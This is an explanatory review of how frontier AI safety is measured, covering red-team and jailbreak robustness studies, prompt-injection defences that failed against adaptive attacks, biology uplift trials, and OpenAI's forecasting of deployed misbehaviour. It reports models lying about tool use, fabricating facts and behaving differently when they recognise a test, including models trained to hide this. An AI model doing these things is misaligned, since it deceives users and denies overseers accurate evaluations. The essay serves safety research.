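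Microsoft's red team uses both people and software. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) report that software lets the team cover more risks and estimate how often a failure occurs. The team still relies on people to choose which risks to test and to recognise new kinds of harm, and on specialists to judge answers about medicine, cybersecurity or weapons. The team bases this view on its experience of more than 80 operations, but it did not test the view by running the same operation with and without human attackers.

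### Fixing what the attackers find

The clearest evidence that fixing failures makes a system harder to break comes from a small experiment reported in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022). The researchers built a filter meant to reject any story continuation in which a character gets hurt. Contractors searched for injuries that the filter missed, and the researchers retrained it on these failures and on paraphrases of them.

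Contractors then attacked both the original filter and the retrained versions, using a tool that helped them find weak points. Each day, the researchers randomly assigned each contractor a filter without telling them which one. The average time to find a new failure doubled, from 13 minutes with the original filter to 26 with the final one. In a smaller test without the tool, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44, and the true increase was probably between 1.5-fold and 3.5-fold. Every filter had trained on the same number of examples, so the improvement came from including the examples attackers had found rather than from more data.

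A conventional test would not have shown this improvement. On ordinary story continuations, the original and retrained filters each missed two or three of 2,447 injuries. Time to failure was more sensitive to such rare mistakes.

The attacks in the experiment's final test resembled those in the training, so the gain might be smaller against a new kind of attack. When the researchers ran their own attacks on the filters, they found more blatant failures than the contractors had, partly because they searched differently. Even the improved time, 26 minutes, is short. An injury in a story is much easier to recognise than, say, a working recipe for a weapon, so a red team for a frontier model would find it harder to know which answers need fixing.

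Companies repeat this process on a much larger scale. Microsoft put its Phi-3 language models through several rounds of attack and repair, and Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that this makes attacks more expensive even though it can never remove every weakness. That is plausible, but their report gives no before-and-after figures. Microsoft's red team identifies risks and leaves the repairs to product teams. Only one of the report's five case studies describes a completed repair, in which a team fixed a conventional software flaw by replacing an outdated video component.

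Published defences have often failed against attackers stronger than the ones their designers tested them on. Nasr and colleagues broke twelve defences, most with attack success rates above 90%, although the majority had originally reported rates near zero. They also ran their attack search on AI assistants with and without filters, which directly measures how much a filter adds. The attacks were prompt injections by an outsider, not by the assistant's user. Without a filter, the search succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in every test scenario, typically after 13 tries. With PIGuard, the most effective filter on that model, it succeeded in 71% of scenarios and typically needed 46 tries. However, PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the assistant completed from 74% to 39%.

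In their human competition, the share of submissions that succeeded rose for five of the six models when a filter called PromptGuard was in place. For Gemini 2.5 Flash it rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. The competition's rules are a better explanation than the filter, which only blocks suspicious text and so is unlikely to help an attacker. Participants could submit as often as they liked and earned more points for shorter attacks, so those who had already succeeded had a reason to keep sending new versions. A raw success rate from a competition can therefore be a poor measure of a defence, even with an undefended model for comparison. The time or money needed for a first success would be less affected by repeat submissions.

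### How long experts need

The best-known measurements of this kind come from UK AISI, whose experts try to find universal jailbreaks, attacks that work across a wide range of harmful requests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness that made the earlier system answer requests about biological misuse. Getting the later system to do so took more than seven hours and a new attack. The two attacks worked about equally well.

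A fortyfold increase is hard to attribute to chance, and AISI links it to the extra layers of protection that several companies had added, including Anthropic's filters and faster repair of known jailbreaks. The comparison supports the view that companies can make jailbreaking much harder, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from red-teaming, because the two systems were different and their developers had changed several things at once. It also rests on two measurements, and the time to a first success can vary a lot with the expert and with luck.

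Comparing attacks on a single model avoids some of these problems. AISI found that the same model took far longer to break for biological misuse than for other harmful requests. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, gives the times as five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other requests. The model's general ability can't explain this gap. The likely cause is the extra protection that developers give to biology, although AISI notes that some kinds of misuse are also easier to block because they have fewer legitimate uses. Across models, AISI found that general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack, and it concludes that the effort a company puts into its safeguards matters most.

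AISI's experts have nevertheless found a universal jailbreak in every system covered by the report. In 2026 they found another, for GPT-5.5, that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Finding it took six hours. A configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying OpenAI's fix, according to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*. A second attempt by the same experts would have shown whether the fix only blocked their original attack or also made a new one harder to find.

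OpenAI's checks partly address this. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says the model is significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol. It re-ran jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing to make sure they no longer worked, and used its latest automated attackers to look for new ones. Re-running old attacks is a good way to catch fixes that have stopped working, but it measures resistance only to attacks the developer already knows. Searching for new attacks is more informative if the automated attackers are strong enough.

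Outside testers can at least use the same attackers on several companies' models. The research organisation FAR.AI did this in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), which estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each jailbroken for under $300. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and the estimated cost for them was at least $14,000. The gap is large enough to show that some companies' safeguards are much better than others', but the test doesn't separate the effect of red-teaming from that of everything else the companies did differently.

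FAR.AI's test was also deliberately easy. FAR.AI's Adam Gleave explained in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the roughly 1,500 attacks did not adapt to the models' replies, so passing shows only that a model meets a minimum standard. OpenAI had devoted more than 700,000 GPU hours to an automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, and GPT-5.6 Sol passed the test. Yet AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that a universal jailbreak has since got the model to help with cyberattacks. The search may have prevented many other jailbreaks, but we can't infer how many from the number of GPU hours.

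### The missing comparisons

None of these studies gave two independent human teams the same model and compared what they found, so it is hard to know how much a red-team report's findings depend on the team rather than the model. If two capable teams found mostly the same failures, a developer would have some reason to think that few easy ones remained. If their findings barely overlapped, there would probably be many more to find. Tests with planted flaws could show what share of those flaws a team catches, but not how well teams agree on unknown failures.

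Anthropic has already had several outside teams attack one family of safeguards. Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, thank AISI, its American counterpart CAISI and FAR.AI for red-teaming "various versions" of the company's newer filters. If the teams attacked different versions, differences in their findings could come from the filters or from the teams. Giving all three teams the same version for the same number of hours would have removed that ambiguity.

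The other missing experiment would compare a released model with a copy that had not gone through red-teaming and repair. Ziegler and colleagues had this control for their story filter, but none of the later measurements has it for a frontier model. The developer could keep the unrepaired copy inside the company and have new attackers try to break both versions without knowing which was which. The result would show how much harder red-teaming had made the model to break, though not how much harm that prevented.

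## Trials that compare people with and without AI help

What someone can do after getting past a model's safeguards depends on the person as well as the model. Most dangerous-capability evaluations test only the model, by asking it questions and scoring its replies. Uplift trials instead compare people who have the model with people who have only other tools, such as web search. Most published trials concern biological weapons, because developers regard help for amateurs in that field as one of the most serious risks their models pose.

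### Test scores and practical help

In early 2025 OpenAI's model o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions from their own specialties. METR points out that until around then, companies could cite poor scores on biology tests to help rule out danger, but that argument no longer works. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models had quickly approached perfect scores on most of the public multiple-choice tests.

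A high score is harder to interpret than a low one. Experts write the questions in technical language and include the relevant facts. A beginner whose experiment has failed may not know which facts are relevant or notice if the model's answer is wrong. Even with the right answer, the beginner has to do the work by hand. Scores can also understate the help a model gives, because a person can ask follow-up questions and check one model against another.

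In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave people descriptions of medical problems and asked them what was wrong and what to do about it. Models working alone identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than a control group without the models.

### The Active Site trial

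The largest laboratory trial of uplift took place in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025, run by the research organisation Active Site. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues reported the results in February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, they worked alone on five tasks that stand in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training, but nobody taught them the techniques or told them which supplies to use.

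An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without their safety classifiers. The researchers blocked every AI tool they knew of for the internet-only group, including AI summaries in search engines. Both groups had taken the same four-hour class on using language models.

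The researchers preregistered the trial, publicly recording their main outcome before it began so that they couldn't later pick whichever outcome looked best. They also blinded the assessment. Couriers mixed the two groups' samples together, and the staff who judged them didn't know who had used a model. The participants knew whether they had a model, which may have affected how hard they tried.

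The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). One more success with models and one fewer without would have reversed the order. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with models to the rate without them runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with anything from models cutting the success rate by about three quarters to models more than doubling it.

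Most of the other measures favoured the model group. In cell culture, one of the core tasks, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059). The model group also succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider and statistically significant (79.7% against 62.5%), but excluding people who dropped out weakens the protection random assignment gives against other differences between the groups.

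Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of them a larger share of the model group than of the comparison group succeeded. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, gives the count as 16 of 17. Both counts are less decisive than they sound because the same people pass through successive steps, so someone who gives up early counts against their group at every later step.

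The researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability that the true effect is positive. Mid-2025 models therefore probably helped these novices a little, but the trial could not reliably distinguish a modest benefit from none. A fivefold improvement is very unlikely.

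Participants with access to the models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but heavy users did no better at cell culture than light users. Participants with and without models both rated YouTube as their most useful resource. Between weeks two and eight, those with models came to see them as less helpful, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped. One interpretation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice or by watching others and which is hard to convey through a text conversation.

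*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later analysis by the biosecurity group SecureBio and RAND, gives reason to doubt that this is the whole explanation. It re-examined the chat logs and laboratory notebooks for one task, which began with a design step that people could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 members of the model group as passing that step, but the later one found that only 29 had a design that could have worked. Twelve people completed the task, which is 41% of the 29 but only 21% of the 56. Many of the others had received bad advice from the models, including mistakes that 2026 models no longer make.

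This makes it more likely that a repeat of the trial with current models would find greater uplift. But the 41% figure probably overstates how well the average novice would do with a correct design, because the people who got the design right may also have been more careful in the laboratory.

### How many people a trial needs

Active Site's researchers had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and outside forecasters also expected more success than there was. About 75 people per group would have been enough to detect a gap that large, but that estimate doesn't apply when success rates are near 5%.

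A trial's power is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. If p₁ and p₂ are the success rates in the two groups, and we use the conventional 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. If a model doubles the success rate from 5% to 10%, then n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025, or about 430 people per group and 860 in total. With 76 people per group, as in Active Site's trial, the power is about 22%, so a trial of that size would miss that doubling nearly four times in five. It would reach 80% power only if the model raised the success rate from 5% to about 20%.

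Hong and colleagues are slightly more optimistic. They estimate that their trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, partly because they tested only for improvement (a one-sided test). That chance is still far too low for a non-significant result to be reassuring.

Choosing an outcome that more people achieve makes a difference easier to detect, but the trial may still need to be large. Reliably detecting a difference as large as the one in cell culture would have taken about 200 people per group. Tracking progress through intermediate steps uses more of the information each participant provides, but reaching an early step isn't dangerous in itself, so someone still has to judge how much the extra progress matters.

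The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR, which got its account from one of the trial's senior authors. That falls between METR's figures for building two major biology benchmarks, $2.9 million and an estimated $0.4 million. METR considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money, since the trial took four people's full attention for more than a year.

### What ten people can show

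Most uplift trials have been much smaller. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten employees with no laboratory experience tried a routine three-day task. Three of the five with OpenAI's o1 finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If o1 made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

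The paper says that three of the five people in the internet group had succeeded after two attempts, but it also reports one success on the first attempt and one more on the second, for a total of two. With only five people in the group, that discrepancy changes the success rate by 20 percentage points. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the success rates don't reflect what novices would manage alone. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that small studies should concentrate on how people use the model and where they go wrong. This seems a better use of ten people than a significance test, and the pilot did find a concrete fault in an earlier version of the AI system, which kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none.

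Developers have used similar numbers to support release decisions. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a trial in which ten non-scientists used the company's new open-weight model, Beam, and ten others used Kimi K3, an existing model. Each had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a pandemic virus. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, and without that person the Kimi average would have been about 1.1.

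Reflection AI acknowledges that the difference isn't statistically significant, but still calls it evidence of a slight safety advantage for Beam. Only three people scored above zero, and two to one is the most even split possible for three people in two groups, so the number of successful participants is no evidence of a difference between the models.

The company also concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial can't support this, because it had no group working with the internet alone and so didn't measure uplift over existing tools. Ten people are also too few to rule out a danger that affects a minority. Even if no Beam user wrote a good plan, the calculation behind the rule of three allows a true success rate of up to 26%. The median score of zero in both groups isn't very reassuring, since a safety team should worry most about the rare person who does well.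 The participant who scored 56 may have been lucky or unusually good at the task, or Kimi K3 may help a few people a great deal. Giving more people the same task would have been the obvious next step.

Reflection AI treated the trial as one piece of evidence among several, and says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models. But Beam's weights are now public, so Reflection AI could not withdraw them if a later trial found a problem.

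### Answers and plans on a computer

The effects look much larger when the task takes place on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had 57 novices work through eight sets of difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

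A ratio can exaggerate an improvement from a low starting point. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post on the study, gives the accuracies as about 5% without models and 17% with them, a substantial gain that still leaves most answers wrong. The study also has a weaker design than Active Site's. Ten of the participants, who answered the written and multiple-choice questions, alternated between working with and without models instead of being randomly assigned. This controls for differences in ability, but practice on earlier questions can affect performance on later ones.

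Models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. Some participants must have rejected good answers or failed to ask for them. On these tests, a model's own score therefore tended to overstate how well its users performed.

Other trials have asked people to write a plan, which experts grade. The first well-known ones date from 2024. RAND compared 15 small teams planning a biological attack, some with models from the summer of 2023 and some without, and found no significant difference. OpenAI recruited 50 biology experts and 50 students, gave some of them GPT-4, and found small gains that weren't significant. Both trials are now mainly of historical interest because the models are so old.

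Anthropic ran several trials in 2025. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes the design of one in which people drafted a plan to acquire a biological weapon. Each group had eight to ten people and up to two days. The control group had basic internet resources, while the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic found that people with Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as the control group. In a later trial, on a virology task, PhD-level biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as those without it. The two ratios don't show which model helped more, because both the people and the task had changed.

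In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed no uplift trials for the other six developers it was reviewing, although OpenAI had run its GPT-4 trial the year before. Amazon has since run a much larger trial, described in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). In it, 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Some used an unnamed model that Amazon had not yet released, and others used ordinary web search. The experts who graded the plans didn't know which group had written them.

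Only the radiological plans met the study's standard for material uplift, and the biological plans showed the least sign of it. Yet experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 19% of the biological plans and 69% of the chemical ones. A model can evidently give expert-level instruction without improving people's plans much more than web search would.

Amazon's standard was strict, so missing it is not evidence that the model had no effect. An improvement had to be statistically significant after a correction for testing many outcomes, cover at least a tenth of the scoring scale, and appear both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised an old one. In the revision test, participants wrote a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. No group revised its plans without the model, so some of any improvement could have come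 from the extra day.

### Why the results differ

| Trial | Participants | Outcome | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Core laboratory tasks completed | Internet | 5.2% with models, 6.6% without |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 novices | Laboratory task completed at first attempt | Internet | 3 of 5 with the model, 1 of 5 without |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Correct answers | Internet | 4.16 times as accurate |
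| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | 8 to 10 per group | Graded plan | Internet | About 2.5 times the score |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 non-experts | Graded plan | Internet | Material uplift in one of four fields |
| Reflection AI | 20 non-scientists | Graded plan | Another model | Average of 0.4 with Beam, 6.6 with Kimi K3 |

The difference in what the trials measured explains the contrast between the first and third rows better than the models do, because Zhang's participants and Active Site's both had OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a computer-based test or a written plan, a novice can copy the model's answer, so the trial partly measures how well the model does alone. In a laboratory, a novice has to carry out the work by hand, and every physical step is another chance to fail.

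If this is right, trials of answers and plans will tend to show more uplift than a real attempt would. But laboratory trials may understate uplift. METR stresses that they measure the participants' skill with AI as well as the model's ability, and 40% of Active Site's model group never uploaded an image, although doing so might have helped them work out what was going wrong. Uplift could grow without any change in the model itself if people get better at using models or other companies build tools that make them easier to use. METR concludes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate AI's real-world effect.

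Both kinds of trial also leave out much of what an attacker would have to do. Active Site supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, and its participants never had to combine the separate tasks into one project. Amazon's experts could only estimate whether a plan would succeed, because testing it would be unethical.

### Novices and experts

*LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that these trials study the wrong people. Experts are closer to being able to cause a catastrophe, so models are likely to make them dangerous first. Unlike a beginner, who needs help at almost every step, a trained biologist may need it at only one or two and is more likely to notice when the model is wrong.

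The trials with experts give this argument some support. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of experts' plans by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and that of students' plans by 0.25, though neither gain was significant. In a 2026 trial reported in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with PhDs wrote virology protocols. They averaged 0.64 out of 1 with the model and 0.37 with only the internet, a significant difference. But *Section 2*, a set of online notes on the card, reports that nobody produced a complete protocol. It also reports an average of 4.3 critical failures per protocol with Mythos Preview, 5.6 with Opus 4.5 and 6.6 with Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 is unlikely to be less helpful than the model it replaced, so at least some of these differences are probably noise.

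Anthropic judged that its later model Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. A trial that finds little uplift for undergraduates can't contradict this judgment.

Novices are still worth testing because they far outnumber experts, and a model that enabled even a small fraction of them to do dangerous laboratory work would greatly increase the number of people able to cause harm. They are also much easier to recruit. METR accepts that the Active Site trial directly addressed only one kind of threat and wants work on expert trials to begin now, but expects them to be harder to run. Researchers would have to find teams of specialists, define success in work nobody has done before, and supervise more hazardous research. No laboratory trial of expert uplift appears to have been published yet, which is a larger gap than the shortage of novice trials.

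### Results that age

Four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running. The researchers gave participants access to the three companies' new models as they were released, including GPT-5 after several weeks, so the result comes from a changing mixture of models. It was already half a year out of date when they published it. The 2026 trials from Amazon, Anthropic and Reflection AI cover newer models, but in all of them the researchers graded written work.

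An old result is least useful when it is reassuring. If novices had done far better with mid-2025 models, we would expect more capable models to help them at least as much. We can infer much less about 2026 models from a 2025 finding of little uplift, especially now that Rodriguez and colleagues have traced some of the failures to mistakes that newer models don't make.

METR replies that a slow trial can still improve the faster tests. Developers can run a benchmark on every new model and use an occasional trial, perhaps twice a year, to check how well the benchmark scores correspond to practical help. The trial also showed how rarely novices succeed with the internet alone, which experts had disagreed about. If a future trial finds an improvement of 15 percentage points, this lasting baseline will make it easier to judge what that means.

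As METR acknowledges, this approach depends on the company being able to tighten safeguards after a release. It can work for a model that stays on the company's own servers, provided the risk in the meantime is tolerable, but not for one whose weights are public. METR also advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them, because good filters can take months to develop.

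Comparing each new model with the previous one may be another way to keep up. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make an AI training program run faster. The Fable group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Nobody in the pilot worked without AI, so it measured the improvement between models, not the total uplift. A biology trial could measure both by adding a third group that has only the internet.

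## Whether tests before release predict behaviour afterwards

Red-team exercises, capability tests and uplift trials mostly happen before a model is released. To find out whether their results hold up afterwards, researchers can either write down a forecast and score it against what users later encounter, or look back at a failure and ask why the tests missed it. Scored forecasts are much better evidence because they count successes as well as failures, but only one large study of this kind seems to exist for frontier models.

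### Forecasts scored against real traffic

OpenAI ran that study on its own models. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, replayed real ChatGPT conversations with a newer model in place of the one that had originally answered. The method has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a message from the user.
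2. Let the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies with an automated audit for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
4. Have another model, working from fixed instructions, count each kind of misbehaviour, and freeze the rates as a forecast.
5. After the release, count again in the same way on real conversations with the new model, and compare.

The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate speech or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a web search. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively, but froze those for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes.

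Williams and colleagues compared how well the simulation and OpenAI's difficult-prompt tests predicted whether the real rate in a category would rise or fall. The difficult prompts are real messages that had led earlier models to misbehave. OpenAI uses these tests for system cards and launch decisions, according to its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). They cover nine of the 20 categories. Across those nine, there were 13 cases in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in seven (54%).

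At 54%, the difficult prompts were about as accurate as a coin toss, which is a concern for tests that inform launch decisions. But the comparison rests on very few cases, because the two methods differed in only five of the 13, and three of those five concerned extremism, the rarest category. The difficult prompts drew no extremist content from any of the four models, so they predicted no change each time. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine cases out of ten and the difficult prompts in seven. The difficult prompts are also meant to show how a model handles the worst requests, and they can do that well even if they are a poor guide to how often ordinary users will see a bad reply.

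The simulation also produces a rate for each behaviour. Across 60 forecasts (20 behaviours for each of three models), predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and OpenAI gives the typical error as a factor of 1.5. The correlation is less impressive than it looks because some behaviours are hundreds of times as common as others, so any forecast that correctly identifies the common ones will correlate strongly with the outcome. From the published figures for GPT-5.4, the correlation with the real rates works out at about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that simply copies the previous model's rates.

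### The forecast of no change

Forecasting that nothing will change takes no work, so a method that requires replaying hundreds of thousands of conversations should be more accurate. Williams and colleagues had publicly registered the hypothesis that their method would be, but for GPT-5.4 it was not. The table shows six of the 20 behaviours, with rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
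|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The researchers scored each forecast by how probable it made the counts they later observed. If a forecast gives a behaviour the rate p, and K of N real replies show it, the score is

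−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

and a lower score is better. The simulation scored better than the no-change forecast on 11 of the 20 behaviours but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66 in a test of whether it was better).

Two common behaviours largely decide that average. The simulation gained a large advantage by correctly predicting that lying about tools would triple, but lost slightly more by predicting that fabricated facts would halve, when they became more common. It would be ahead overall if fabricated facts were left out, and much further behind if lying about tools were left out instead. "No better than assuming no change" is therefore a fair report of the registered test, but a weak basis for predicting how the method will do on the next model.

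The simulation came closer to the actual rate than the no-change forecast did for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. Developers care most about these cases, but nobody knows before release which behaviours will change that much. Selecting only behaviours that changed also biases the comparison against the no-change forecast.

The largest error was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The real rate was 21 times the forecast. To find the cause, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Because the model and the conversations were the same, any remaining difference from real traffic had to come from flaws in their imitation of ChatGPT. Those flaws caused most of the largest errors, and with a perfect imitation the worst error would have been about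 2.5-fold. OpenAI says it has since fixed the main suspected flaw, but how much that helps won't be clear until forecasts for another release are checked against real traffic.

OpenAI registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts before the release, then improved the simulation and registered a second set six weeks later, after the release but before anyone on the team had seen the outcomes. Only the first set came early enough for a decision-maker to use. On average it scored better than rates estimated from the difficult prompts, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.13). The final comparison has p = 0.047, but the researchers had corrected mistakes in their data after seeing the results, and they don't treat it as confirmation.

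### What the simulation leaves out

OpenAI chose the behaviours, supplied the model that counted them and studied only its own releases. It registered its forecasts in advance, which limits how far these choices could have biased the results, and it published several unflattering results. Other developers' models might still be easier or harder to predict. The conversations came only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data, and they exclude business accounts, software built on OpenAI's models and any conversation with an attached file.

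OpenAI says the method cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, so it misses severe harms that are rarer than that. A clean result is weak evidence about rare failures for the same reason. The study also counts bad replies and doesn't follow what users did with them, so it is evidence that a test can predict behaviour, but not that it can predict harm.

An auditor with no access to OpenAI's data could make a rough forecast from public conversations, although checking it would require data on real use. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but forecasts from these older conversations still correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 64% of the time, significantly more often than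 chance.

### Models that recognise a test

Tests can also fail to predict later behaviour because the model recognises that it is being tested. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, is common in current models. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a 2026 review posted on the forum LessWrong, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 10 to 15% of behavioural audits, up from 1 to 3% for earlier models.

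Williams and colleagues measured how the rate depends on the setting, using GPT-5.2. They gave a fresh copy of the model a complete transcript and asked whether the transcript came from a test or from real use. They also searched the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, for statements that it was being tested for alignment and for any reasoning about oversight.

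| Measure | Ordinary tests | Simulated deployment | Real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript classified as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | Within 2.6 times the real rate | 0.018% |
| Reasoning about oversight | 0.84–76.0% | Within 2.6 times the real rate | 0.12% |

The model mostly relied on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of its mistakes on real traffic involved people who were informally testing ChatGPT or doing their homework. Replaying real conversations removes most of these cues, which is a good reason to use the method even where its forecasts are mediocre. However, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations, and a new model continuing an older model's conversation might detect that the earlier replies don't sound like its own.

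Counting how often models write that they are being tested probably misses much of their awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found an internal signal in each of six open-weight models that separated test prompts from ordinary ones fairly well. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to an honesty test contained no sign of awareness. The strength of the signal on a given prompt barely predicted whether the model would mention being tested. The signal may partly reflect the style of the prompts, since benchmark questions look so different from ordinary chats.

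### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Recognising a test distorts the result only if the model then behaves differently. The evidence on how often this happens is mixed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when Anthropic adjusted Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to suppress its remarks about being tested, the model in some cases became more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. Bharadwaj describes a similar result from a study by the company Goodfire and UK AISI, which found that newer open-weight models mentioned tests more often and that this made them look safer than they were.

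*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who added remarks about being tested to the reasoning of open-weight models, or removed such remarks, and saw at most small changes in the answers. It also cites an earlier experiment in which this kind of edit changed how often models took covert actions.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to write code in a slightly different style when they appeared to be under test. After they removed every detectable mention of testing from one model's reasoning, the gap in coding style between apparent tests and other tasks was still seven percentage points. In a smaller model, it was 65 points.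 Editing the reasoning can therefore leave behaviour unchanged even when recognising a test affects it. But the researchers deliberately trained these models to behave this way, so the experiment shows that hidden test-dependent behaviour is possible, but not how common it is.

The direction of the effect can vary too. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated them as tests of its ability than when it treated them as tests of its boundaries. A dangerous-capability evaluation and a refusal test could therefore shift the same model's compliance in opposite directions.

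So far, these findings have cast doubt on test scores without giving developers a way to correct them. Heidari and colleagues report that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned so often that it was being tested that the results would have been unreliable.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

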